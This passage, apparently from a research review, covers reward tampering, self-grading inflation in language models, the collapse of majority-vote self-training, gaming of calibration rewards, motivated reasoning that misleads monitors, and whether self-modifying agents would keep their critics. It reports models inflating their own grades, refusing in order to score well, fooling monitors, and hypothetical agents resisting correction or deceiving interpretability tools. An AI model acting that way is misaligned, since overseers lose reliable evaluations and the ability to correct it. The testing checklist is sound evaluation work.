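| Short-horizon training with approval | No single action can corrupt its own rating, and the supervisor foresees the consequences | One large step includes both the tampering and the reward for it |

Some of these designs can make up for one another's weaknesses. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining rewards based on beliefs with an agent that judges by its present reward function and doesn't resist corrections, which protects both the function and its inputs. They also propose an agent that learns its goal in an uninfluenceable way but doesn't resist changes to the learning process, so that people can switch the process off if it stops responding to them. A tampering detector is safer with decoupled approval than with ordinary rewards,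 because training doesn't then favour the forms of tampering that the detector misses.

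## Testing whether a system inflates its own evaluations

Each design for protecting feedback assumes that there is some part of the feedback that the agent can't change. That assumption fails when a language model grades its own work and learns from the grade, because the grade is part of its output. Developers already ask models to criticise their own drafts and review their own code. To find out whether such grades still reflect the quality of the work, a tester has to compare them with a measurement that the model doesn't produce.

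In November 2025, Africa and Ting made this comparison in a small controlled experiment. They also proved what an ideal agent would do if it could set its own reward.

### Why a false grade beats honest work

In the proof, the agent's actual reward depends only on what it observes, while the reward the designer intends depends on the true state of the world. Africa and Ting make four assumptions:

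- Rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- One action, a_w, manipulates the observation so that the expected reward is 1, whatever the state.
- Actions that do the task have an expected reward of at most r_task, which is less than 1.
- The manipulating action is available in every state.

Under these assumptions, a_w is worth more than any task action. An agent that always takes a_w earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent could earn. An agent that does the task once earns at most r_task on that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, even if it behaves perfectly from then on. The advantage of manipulating is therefore at least

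1/(1 − γ) − r_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r_task

which is positive. If honest work earns 0.8 and γ is 0.9, manipulating from the start is worth 10, while working for one step first is worth at most 9.8. The discount factor drops out of the result, so even an agent that counts only its immediate reward prefers to manipulate.

When a model grades itself, its action is a pair (y, g), where y is the answer and g is a grade from 0 to 1. If the reward is g, the model gets the maximum reward for any answer it grades 1.

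The lemma assumes most of what it proves, since it gives the agent a perfect, permanent and penalty-free way to raise its reward. It also describes the best policy, which training may not find. It predicts only that an ideal agent's grades will stop depending on its answers, not that the answers will be bad, because a good summary graded 1 earns exactly as much reward as nonsense graded 1.

### An experiment with three conditions

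Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Training used REINFORCE for 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, so each example came up five times. The prompts, data and training method stayed the same, and only the source of the reward changed.

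| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score, and the self-grade is ignored |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest condition is needed because Selfgrade and Control differ in two ways. A model in the Selfgrade condition has to produce a grade and also earns reward from it. If its grades were too high, a comparison with Control couldn't show whether the reward was responsible, since language models may be overconfident when grading themselves. The Honest condition uses the same prompts as Selfgrade and removes only the connection between grade and reward.

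The Honest condition doesn't train the model to grade accurately either. REINFORCE makes a grade more likely when it accompanies a good answer, but the reward for a given answer doesn't depend on the grade. The updates to the grade therefore cancel on average, as the corrupted ratings did in decoupled approval. Any inflation in this condition mostly reflects how the model graded itself before training.

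### How much the grades rose

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. In the more extreme of two sets of figures for summarisation, the Selfgrade reward reaches about 0.95 while accuracy is about 0.05. Inflation is about 0.92 when the self-grade is the reward and about 0.55 when it is ignored. The paper's written summary of its findings gives a reward near 1.0, accuracy around 0.5 and inflation of 0.41, with almost none (−0.02 to +0.03) when the grade is ignored.

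The two sets differ on whether the models overrated themselves when they had nothing to gain. A post introducing the work, *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, describes the models in the Honest condition as "still overconfident", which fits the higher figures better. But both sets give nearly the same estimate of what control over the reward adds. The difference between the conditions is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37 in one and about 0.4 in the other. Without the middle condition, a tester who had only the higher figures would have attributed the whole 0.92 to the reward.

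Inflation was smaller on the other tasks, at about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. This is compatible with the lemma, because nothing penalises a right answer. It is also a warning to testers that a system can keep doing good work after its grades stop measuring that work.

Africa and Ting attribute the larger effect on summarisation to ambiguity, because a good summary is harder to define than a correct sum. Low scores may also explain it, since under the lemma the gain from cheating is 1 − r_task, which is largest where honest work scores lowest. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because summarisation was both the most ambiguous and the lowest-scoring task.

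The low scores may be partly due to ROUGE, the outside score for summaries. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary that uses different words can score low. Even the models trained on ROUGE reached only about 0.20, so training on it would have closed only about 0.15 of the 0.95 gap between the self-graded summaries and a perfect score. The high self-grades may therefore have been less inflated than the low ROUGE scores suggest, but they still could not be used to measure quality.

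Other questions remain open because the experiment was small. Llama inflated its grades earlier and more strongly than Mistral, which Africa and Ting take as support for their prediction that the problem grows with scale. But the two models are almost the same size and come from different developers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of scale. Cheating was also as simple as possible, since the model only had to write a high number. Larger models might not inflate their grades this way, or might find subtler ways to influence an evaluation.

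It is also unknown what happens after 500 rounds. A commenter noticed that Llama's arithmetic accuracy rose slightly near the end. Africa replied that the rise was within wide error bands and that he hadn't trained the models for longer. The training rule gives some reason to doubt that accuracy would recover. It uses the difference between each reward and a running average of earlier ones. If the average keeps nine-tenths of its old value each round and the reward stays at 1, an initial difference of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.06 after twenty rounds. That difference drives learning for both the answer and the grade, so once every grade is 1, the model soon learns almost nothing from the reward.

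### Rewarding the majority answer

A model can also influence its reward without explicitly grading its answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical language model, answer each problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it.

Suppose 20 of the 32 attempts give the answer 12, and the other 12 give the correct answer, 15. The average reward is 20/32, or about 0.63, but only 0.38 of the attempts are correct. Further training on this problem alone would move the reward towards 1 and the accuracy towards 0. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that such training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

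The method nevertheless worked well at first. On two of three training sets, it roughly matched training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy on separate tests initially rose at a similar rate, then collapsed somewhere between steps 400 and 600. The self-assigned reward jumped at the same time. By the end, the model responded to every problem with almost random text followed by the same final answer.

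This pattern also occurs with rewards other than majority voting. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards based on agreement with rewards based on confidence, such as how strongly the model favours each next word. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing of the fall depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness. Training on very small sets of problems avoided the collapse, apparently because a model can settle on an answer to each of a few problems without finding one response that fits them all.

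Shafayat and colleagues also tested a remedy that bears on Demski's argument. They collected the original model's majority answers before training and used them as fixed labels. The labels included the original model's mistakes, but the model in training could no longer change them. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated votes, and performance was comparable. An evaluator can therefore be worth protecting even if it is no more accurate than the system it evaluates.

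### Why wrong votes can still teach the right lesson

The method works even though it can reward wrong majority answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at the update from a whole batch of problems. Every problem changes the same internal numbers, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on how the model answers that problem.

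The effect of the mistakes depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. A signal that many problems share grows in proportion to the number of problems, while unrelated errors grow only with the square root of that number. Going from 4 problems to 256 multiplies a shared signal by 64 but unrelated errors by only 8.

Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority votes with the update from correct answers on five models at the start of training. They used separate halves of the problems so that shared sampling noise wouldn't make the two updates look alike. After they corrected for the remaining noise, the directions of the updates agreed within the margin of error on every model. In one model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still raised the expected true score on 82 per cent of them.

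The researchers also deliberately reversed some of the correct rewards. If each reward is reversed independently with probability ε, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times its proper size, so reversing 30 per cent of the rewards shrinks the expected update to 40 per cent of that size without changing its direction. In the experiments, the direction was indeed preserved. But when the researchers reversed the same share by a rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the direction was lost.

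These results are evidence against treating every self-generated reward as corrupt. They also explain why a short test can mislead, since early mistakes differ from problem to problem and mostly cancel, but a model that learns to give one answer to everything makes the same mistake everywhere. Wilson and colleagues found the agreement at every checkpoint they examined, yet training on correct answers ultimately produced more accurate majority answers.

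### Accurate confidence in a useless answer

Some training methods reward a model for accurately stating how likely its answer is to be right. Unlike rewarding high grades, this penalizes inflated confidence, but the model can still make its forecast accurate by answering badly, because it controls both the answer and the forecast.

Under squared error, a model with a 0.6 chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.24 if it reports 0.6. If it refuses to answer and reports 0, the loss is 0. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports a case of this kind in a model trained first for correct answers and then only for accurate confidence. The confidence reward rose, while the responses became very short. In one, the model gave a confidence of 0.003 and asked for more information.

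The paper recommends rewarding correctness at the same time, which keeps the model working on the task. But if the penalty for miscalibration is too large relative to that reward, the model can score better by refusing to answer hard questions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the model loses twice the squared error of its stated confidence. With a 0.3 chance of being right, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, while refusing with a confidence of 0 earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes the thresholds at which refusing becomes better and found that a small Qwen model could end up answering "Unknown" with confidence 0.

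This is the same problem as the steering forecaster, except that the event being forecast is the model's own answer. A tester who checked only whether confidence matched accuracy would miss it.

### Reasoning that serves a trained preference

Reward can also affect how a model explains its choices. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a preferred conclusion. In five settings, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to write out its reasoning before answering. One version learned to comply with harmful requests, and the other four learned to prefer immediate rewards, delayed rewards, safe options and risky options, respectively.

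In each of ten training rounds, the researchers generated 16 responses to every prompt and trained the model towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest-scoring one. They then tested the model on about 60 new examples with written principles that opposed what it had learned. For instance, a model trained to choose immediate rewards was told to favour long-term benefit. It increasingly ignored the principles and reinterpreted them to justify its choice. In one case it played down a larger future reward by writing, "I may not even need it in a year".

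A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its ratings rose over training in all five settings. To check these ratings, one of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand. The researcher's scores matched the model's exactly for 27 examples and were within one point for 46.

The reasoning also misled a small monitor, an untrained copy of the same Llama model. In a growing number of cases, the monitor correctly identified a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. The larger Gemini model made this mistake on at most 2 of about 60 examples. Reading the tested system's reasoning can therefore make an evaluator less accurate. A tester can check for this by asking the evaluator for a verdict on the answer before showing it the reasoning.

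Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Their training data also conflicted entirely with the later instructions, a harsher conflict than in most real training.

### Models that rate their own actions

A model may overrate its work even when no training reward depends on the rating. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge code and other actions, presented either in a fresh conversation or as something the model had just done.

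In one test, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Automatic tests checked whether each patch worked. The ratings were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one.

| How the patch was presented | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a fresh conversation | 0.99 |
| In the model's previous turn | 0.92 |
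| In the same response as the rating | 0.89 |

Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. In another test, instructions hidden in the code had led the models to write insecure patches, and one arrangement made a monitor five times as likely to approve them. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated disclosing confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but as 0 when it was the one disclosing them.

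The bias appeared when the conversation showed the patch as the model's own work, and it was strongest when the model had just written the patch. Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. Models using the same rating format achieved an AUROC of 0.99 when they judged code by other models, so a developer who tested a monitor only on other systems' stored outputs would have missed the problem.

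The effect didn't appear for every combination of model and task, and the tests were simpler than long real-world jobs. But they show that inflated self-evaluation doesn't require an incentive, so a tester should expect some even where the grade doesn't affect reward.

### False rewards and false beliefs

Demski warned about an agent that corrupts the predictions it learns from. In Africa and Ting's narrower experiment, the models had no learned critic, only a running average of past rewards, and they falsified the reward itself. This corresponds to tampering with the meter on route B, which protecting the predictor doesn't prevent.

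The experiment also doesn't show that the models came to believe their summaries were good. A model can write a grade of 1 because that grade earns reward, without any change in how it would judge the summary elsewhere. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), for example, describes a small Qwen model that gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated science questions after 846 steps of training on majority answers. On a question about a sugar solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams in its reasoning, then answered 0 and received the full reward because all its other attempts had also answered 0.

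Written reasoning isn't a direct record of what a model believes, so the example doesn't prove that the model's knowledge was undamaged. But the model could evidently still produce the right answer, and the reward had changed what it submitted. Khullar and colleagues' results also suggest that a biased rating doesn't have to reflect a lasting false belief, since a fresh conversation usually restored the better judgement.

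Howe and Carroll's experiments come closer to Demski's concern, because training for a result changed the reasoning that was supposed to lead to it. However, the reward came from an outside score that the models couldn't alter. A biased explanation might come from a biased judgement or only from a learned way of presenting a choice. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also studies what models say, measuring how training on human preferences makes them more indifferent to the truth of their statements.

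To test whether training has changed a model's beliefs or only the grades it gives, a tester could show the trained model pairs of answers in a fresh conversation, without saying who wrote them or rewarding the choice. If it picks the better answer as often as it did before training, its judgement is probably intact and only its grades have become unreliable. If it picks the better answer less often, training may have damaged its judgement too, although it could also be repeating a habit. For an agent with a critic, persistent errors in the critic's predictions are more direct evidence of corruption.

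### A checklist for testers

1. **Measure the task independently.** Use correct answers, automatic tests or human judgements that the system can't influence, and measure how well it does the task as well as how accurately it grades itself. Otherwise, a model that refuses every question with a confidence of 0 will pass. A second model isn't independent if it learns from the first one's grades. In the discussion of their experiment, Africa expected that models grading each other would also inflate, because the reward would only pass through another model on its way back.

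2. **Include a condition in which the evaluation has no effect on reward.** Keep the prompts and training the same, and subtract the inflation in this condition from the inflation in the ordinary one. What remains is the effect of letting the evaluation control the reward. This comparison may become less reliable with more capable models. The post on the experiment warns that a model that understands its situation could inflate its grades to influence people's trust or a decision to deploy it, even if its training reward came from elsewhere.

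3. **Follow the gap between the reading and the truth throughout training.** A single early test could have approved the models that later collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding back 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, with correct answers, was enough to identify roughly when to stop. Small samples can miss a small gap, however. At an accuracy of about one half, 100 checked answers leave an uncertainty of about 0.10 either way, and 1,600 reduce it to about 0.025. Where correct answers are scarce, the level of agreement can serve as an early warning. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement among a model's answers rose much faster under majority voting than under training with correct answers. Rising agreement isn't proof of corruption, since a model that is improving will also agree with itself more often, so it should prompt a new check against the truth.

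4. **Test evaluators on the system's own live outputs.** Let the system produce an action and rate it exactly as it will in use, then have a fresh conversation rate the same action. If the ratings differ, use the fresh conversation for monitoring and set approval thresholds from live results. Changing the model internally is a less dependable repair. *Breaking the Mirror* reversed up to 97 per cent of cases in which a model unfairly preferred its own output, but the same intervention made its legitimate judgements unstable.

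## Whether a capable agent would keep the protected part

Outside measurements and protected predictors only help while the agent does not change its own design. A more capable agent may be able to rewrite its code, retrain its parts or build its own replacement. The agent has a reason to remove the predictor's protection if that would serve its goals. A design is reflectively stable if the agent would not change it even if it could. In 2019, Demski doubted that a protected predictor is reflectively stable.

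### One agent or two

Demski and Garrabrant stress that an agent is a physical system whose parts can be modified. If it judges everything by expected utility, it can also ask whether replacing its own predictor would increase expected utility. The worry doesn't depend on the overdramatised picture in *The Credit Assignment Problem* of two agents, one seeking utility and the other accuracy.

A design "tiles" if an agent built on it would choose to build its successors on the same design. Demski suspected that a system with a protected layer for beliefs can't tile. This would be strange, because he also thought that the agent needs the protection to learn, and an agent that removed the protection would destroy the structure that made it an agent.

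He suggested that the puzzle might come from a mistaken view of agents. A full agent optimises through every available channel of influence, and a partial agent through only some of them. The forecaster trained with a stop-gradient is a partial agent because it ignores its effect on the event. If learning only ever produces partial agents, then a predictor that the agent leaves alone is one more channel it doesn't use, and the design contains no contradiction.

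### The conjecture that learning always leaves some myopia

In *Partial Agency*, Demski recalls that he had long expected all capable agents to tend towards full agency, since more channels of influence get them more of what they want. He also expected attempts to engineer anything less to fail. He began to doubt this because partial agency seemed to be everywhere, including in evolution and in ordinary predictive learning. To learn, a system has to do roughly the same thing repeatedly and get feedback, which means treating some stretches of experience as separate.

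Later in the series he turned the doubt into a conjecture that no learning system will eventually learn to make every change that benefits some of its decisions and harms none. He argued that learning to act always requires predictions, either learned or built in, and that relying on predictions always makes an agent myopic in some way.

His example for the second step is the logical inductor, the idealised reasoner whose beliefs are market prices. It fails a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the variant, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor did. A decision-maker that relies on a logical inductor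 will therefore know whether the opaque box is full, see no reason to leave the $1,000, and take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

The inductor's beliefs are correct throughout. The agent loses because it treats the prediction as settled and ignores how its own way of deciding influenced that prediction. Demski notes that the agent can avoid this by choosing a whole policy earlier, before it knows too much. But he says that for any particular version of this repair, someone can construct a problem in which the agent should have chosen even earlier.

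This kind of myopia can be unstable. Suppose an agent that discounts the future faces a series of Newcomb problems, spaced far apart. Today it takes both boxes, because the extra $1,000 is immediate and any benefit to its reputation from taking one box would come much later. But it discounts next time's $1,000,000 and $1,000 equally, so it would like to take only one box then, and would bind its later self to do so if it could. Demski saw that this counts against his conjecture. Systems often have a reason to make themselves more consistent, so if training brings an agent close to full agency, the agent might complete the change itself.

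Hubinger raised the further difficulty that a fuller agent may be simpler to describe than a partial one, and so easier for training to find. Demski replied that strategic manipulators should still lose in the long run, even if they are common early on. A commenter proposed evolutionary algorithms as a counterexample, but withdrew it when Demski pointed out that free riders in the population would share the benefits of any manipulation.

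The first step of the argument is also weak, since REINFORCE can learn to act without a predictor. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not help a designer much, because it implies only that an agent will ignore some channel of influence. The designer needs the agent to ignore the specific channel that leads to its own predictor.

### A tool that does not share its owner's goals

Byrnes's answer to the worry doesn't depend on the conjecture. In a reply to Demski, he offered himself as a counterexample. He wants his beliefs to be accurate, and he thinks of the part of his mind that produces them as a pocket calculator, which helps him achieve his goals without sharing them.

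*Reward Is Not Enough* develops the comparison with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Byrnes would enjoy having access to it and wouldn't mind that it pursues checkmate rather than world peace. If he could rewrite his own brain, he might adjust a few things, but he wouldn't use the reward that trains his planning to train his eyesight too. If he did, he would see whatever he wished to see, like Ned with his spiders.

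Rohin Shah argued in the comments on *Partial Agency* that nobody wants to minimise the gap between beliefs and reality for its own sake, since accuracy is useful for other goals. Demski agreed, but added that this doesn't explain how the part that pursues accuracy should work. A shopkeeper wants a calculator to help her make a profit, but it has to add correctly whether or not she likes the total. Demski concluded that agents close to full agency will often want some of their parts to be partial. He also concedes in the post that it makes little sense to call an agent "partial" just because it refuses to wirehead.

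The two agents then become one agent and a tool, as long as the predictor really is a tool. Byrnes states this condition, saying he would want AlphaZero to share his goals if it were an arbitrarily powerful goal-seeker, but the program as its developers originally wrote it is not one. A predictor that corrects itself case by case also meets the condition. One that plans ahead to make itself accurate may not, because it could improve its accuracy by making the agent's life more predictable. The predictor's myopia therefore has a second benefit, which is that the rest of the agent has less reason to replace the predictor.

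Byrnes claims only that an agent with differently trained parts can be reflectively stable. He accepts that some such agents aren't, and that parts may try to trick or hack one another. He would gladly change his own brainstem, for example, which makes him turn back from safe footbridges.

### Editing the critic on the two routes

Suppose an agent has learned that route A brings 0.8 a day and route B brings 0.3. It then finds it can permanently set the critic's estimate for B to 1.0, after which it would take B every day. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant daily amount is worth ten times that amount in total.

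| What the agent counts | Value of leaving the critic alone | Value of the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reward, foreseeing that the edit will send it down B | 8 | 3 | Keeps the honest critic |
| The critic's reading | 8 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Actual reward, but assuming that it will go on taking A | 8 | 8 | Has no preference, so it may make the edit by accident |

Byrnes's reply holds for the first agent, which reasons as he does. It doesn't need to value accuracy for its own sake, because it can see that a false estimate would leave it 5 worse off. The second agent understands the edit just as well and makes it because of that understanding, so greater intelligence would not help. The third agent has the right goal but doesn't realise that the edit will change its own behaviour.

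An agent has to judge its critic with the beliefs it already has, so reflective stability can preserve a bad critic as well as a good one. Suppose an earlier fault fixed B's estimate at 0.9 and stopped the critic from learning. Somebody then offers to restore an honest copy, which would send the agent down A. The agent estimates that keeping the faulty critic is worth 9 and restoring the honest one is worth 8, so it refuses the repair even if it cares about actual reward. Demski noticed a similar circularity in machine learning generally, where a system needs beliefs to get started but can justify the results only by relying on those beliefs.

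### Why an agent would want its critic to keep learning

The first agent in the table could also freeze its honest critic at 0.8 and 0.3, but a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 explains why it usually shouldn't. If an agent can look at free evidence before choosing, its expected utility is never lower than if it chooses without looking, and it is higher unless the same action would be best whatever the evidence turned out to be. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions of the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

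Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that workers have repaved route B, which would raise its reward from 0.3 to 1.0. A free and reliable report will show whether they have. Each entry below is the reward multiplied by the probability of that report.

| Report | Take A | Take B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaved | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Not repaved | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

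Without the report, the agent has to pick one column for both cases, so the best it can expect is 0.80. With the report, it can pick the better entry in each row and expects 0.86. The proof generalises this. Let f(k, j) be the value of action j when the evidence is k, weighted by the probability of that evidence. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(k, j)

because choosing separately in each row can't do worse than using one column throughout.

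If repaving raised B's reward only to 0.7, the agent would take A whatever was in the report, so the report would have no value. The theorem therefore gives the agent a reason to keep a critic only if the critic might change the agent's choice.

The philosopher Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof assumes gathering the evidence costs nothing and does not affect the outcome. He recalls a film in which Costello tests whether a match is dry by lighting it, which uses up the match. A forecast that changes the event it describes also breaks the second assumption.

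The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. On the two routes, such an agent would take A after hearing that B was repaved, and B after hearing that it wasn't. Its expected payoff would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45, so it would do better to ignore the report and expect 0.80. The theorem doesn't show that an agent should value evidence if it expects its actor to rewrite the conclusions, so protecting the predictor is part of what makes it worth consulting.

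Good's theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it would be evidence of. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, and the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. If it doesn't look, taking that box alone is worth $900,000. If it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, which is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Looking is therefore worth only 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so the agent refuses free information.

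Skyrms also shows that the theorem needs very few assumptions about how the agent learns, provided that the agent trusts its future beliefs. Let p* stand for a set of probabilities that it might hold later, and q for any claim about the world. The condition is

P(q | my later probabilities are p*) = p*(q)

If the agent found out that it would later give a probability of 0.9 to B being repaved, it would adopt 0.9 now. This condition makes precise what it means for an agent to trust its own predictor. When it is met, the theorem holds even if the agent can't describe the evidence in advance, and even if it only thinks. A critic rigged to always report that B is repaved doesn't meet the condition, because its report tells the agent nothing about B.

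### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove general results about agents much like the three in the table. At each step, their agents choose an ordinary action and the policy or utility function they will use next. In this model, an agent can make any such change and knows its consequences.

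A hedonistic agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at that point, so its best plan is to install a function that gives everything the maximum value. The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. In the worst case, such an agent would then care only about surviving.

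An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes its policy will stay the same when it predicts its later actions. It is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage its own circuits by accident.

A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts how a modified version of itself will actually behave. This extends the rule of judging plans by the present reward function to plans that change the agent itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent starts with an optimal policy by this standard, every later version will act as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function.

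The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a version that still acts optimally chooses a successor that would do worse after some possible observation. It could have taken the same action in the world and handed control to the original policy instead, which would have given it a higher expected utility, so its choice of successor wasn't optimal. In 2012 Hibbard had proved only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. That guarantee is weaker because it also holds for ignorant agents, which are indifferent to whether they modify themselves.

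The result supports Byrnes, but it doesn't prove that an agent would keep its predictor. The agents in the model can change their policy or utility function, but they can't change their beliefs, and their modifications don't affect what they observe. In effect, the theorem assumes a protected predictor and shows that an agent with one won't knowingly spoil its later choices. The realistic agent in the two-route example avoids the edit only because it judges the edit with beliefs the edit hasn't changed. Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chessboard program so that it reports victories.

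A realistic agent may also preserve the wrong things. It will resist a correction to a badly specified utility function. If its designers meant the function to change as it learns, the agent will want to stop learning. It may remove any routine that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

The repaved road shows how this could affect a critic. Suppose no report is available, but a single trip on B would reveal which road is better. The trip has an expected reward of 0.51, which is 0.29 less than a day on A. There is a 0.3 chance that B turns out to be better by 0.2 on every later day, an expected gain of 0.06 a day. At a discount factor of 0.9, all the later days together count as much as 9 days now, so the expected later gain is 0.54 and the agent takes the trip. At 0.8, they count as only 4 days, the expected later gain is 0.24, and the agent stays on A.

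Good's theorem doesn't rule this out because the agent has to give something up to gather the evidence. An agent can therefore endorse an accurate critic and still decline to gather some of the evidence the designer wanted it to have. A designer who builds in occasional trips on B can't assume that a self-modifying agent will keep making them.

### The fraught valley

These proofs describe an agent whose goal is already settled when it gains the ability to modify itself. In a system that learns, the goal and the ability develop together. Byrnes divides training into stages according to how far each has developed. Early on, the part that plans is too incapable, or knows too little about itself, to undermine the other parts. The agent may then enter what he calls the "Fraught Valley", where it can undermine its parts but has no wish to preserve them. Late in training, if all goes well, the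 agent understands how it works and endorses the arrangement.

Suppose the agent on the two routes still counts the critic's reading rather than actual reward. While it can't edit the critic, counting the reading does no harm, and more training might teach it to count actual reward instead. If it learns to edit the critic first, it will lock the estimate for B at 1.0. Later training that relies on the critic can't correct the goal, because the edited critic will reinforce taking B.

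Byrnes gives two cases of this race. In one, designers use interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, to install good motives in the planner and check them. They have to finish before the planner can deceive the tools. In the other, the system builds its model of the world from scratch. At first it has no concept of a person or of objective reality, so designers can't give it a goal that depends on those concepts. They have to let it learn for a while, then start teaching it the goal as soon as it has the concepts.

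Byrnes proposes shortening the period between the early and later stages from both ends. Obstacles that make the protected parts harder to corrupt will prolong the early stage. He doesn't expect them to hold against a superintelligent adversary, but thinks each small delay is useful. Designers can also try to bring the later stage forward by teaching the agent early on the concepts it needs to accept correction, and postponing what it learns about itself. They might even build parts of its world model by hand. Byrnes calls the prospect "a terrifying awful mess" but not necessarily impossible.

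One practical weakness of the plan is that designers need to know which stage an agent has reached. An agent that leaves its critic alone may endorse it, or may not yet have found a way to change it. Byrnes regards this as part of the general problem of deception, because the line between an agent's own parts and the outside systems that monitor it is arbitrary. Once the planner has a reason to mislead an outside monitor, it may do so just as it may mislead an internal predictor.

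### Reasoning as a series of choices

Even an agent that wants an honest predictor may not want to protect it completely. A commenter on Demski's post observed that people solve integrals by searching through possible manipulations, much as a chess player searches through moves, rather than by making small corrections to a guess. Demski agreed that highly capable agents seem to need the ability to search this way.

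However, if an agent chooses its own reasoning steps, its goals can influence its beliefs. It can decide which arguments to examine and when to stop, and it may stop as soon as it reaches a conclusion that makes its conduct look good. Demski wanted a framework that would let agents reason strategically without corrupting their learning, but he didn't have one.

Skyrms's condition does limit the damage. If an agent trusts its later beliefs in his sense, its present belief must equal the average of the beliefs it might end up with. Suppose it now gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that B is the better route. However it chooses its arguments and stopping point, its probability of reaching a belief of 0.8 or more is at most 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. To achieve that maximum, it must in all other cases end up certain that the claim is false. The agent's choices can change how often its belief crosses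 a threshold, but they can't raise the average.

This limit applies only if the predictor takes into account why each argument came up, as the informed predictor did when the actor showed it the better of two reports. It doesn't apply to a reasoner that looks only for arguments in favour of B and treats them as though it had found them by chance.

The danger also depends on how easily somebody can check the conclusion. If an agent claims that the integral of 2x cos(x²) is sin(x²), differentiating the answer shows that it is right, however the agent found it. In such cases, a designer can let the agent search in any way and protect only the check. Nobody can check a claim about how a road will hold up over the next ten years in this way until those years have passed. The designer must then either restrict how the agent reasons, which may prevent it from finding good arguments, or accept some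 risk of bias.

Byrnes thinks a sufficiently intelligent and determined actor could use any influence over its predictor to corrupt it. He would still allow useful influence. He doesn't say how much ability an agent would lose under a given restriction, and a designer would have to find that out by experiment.
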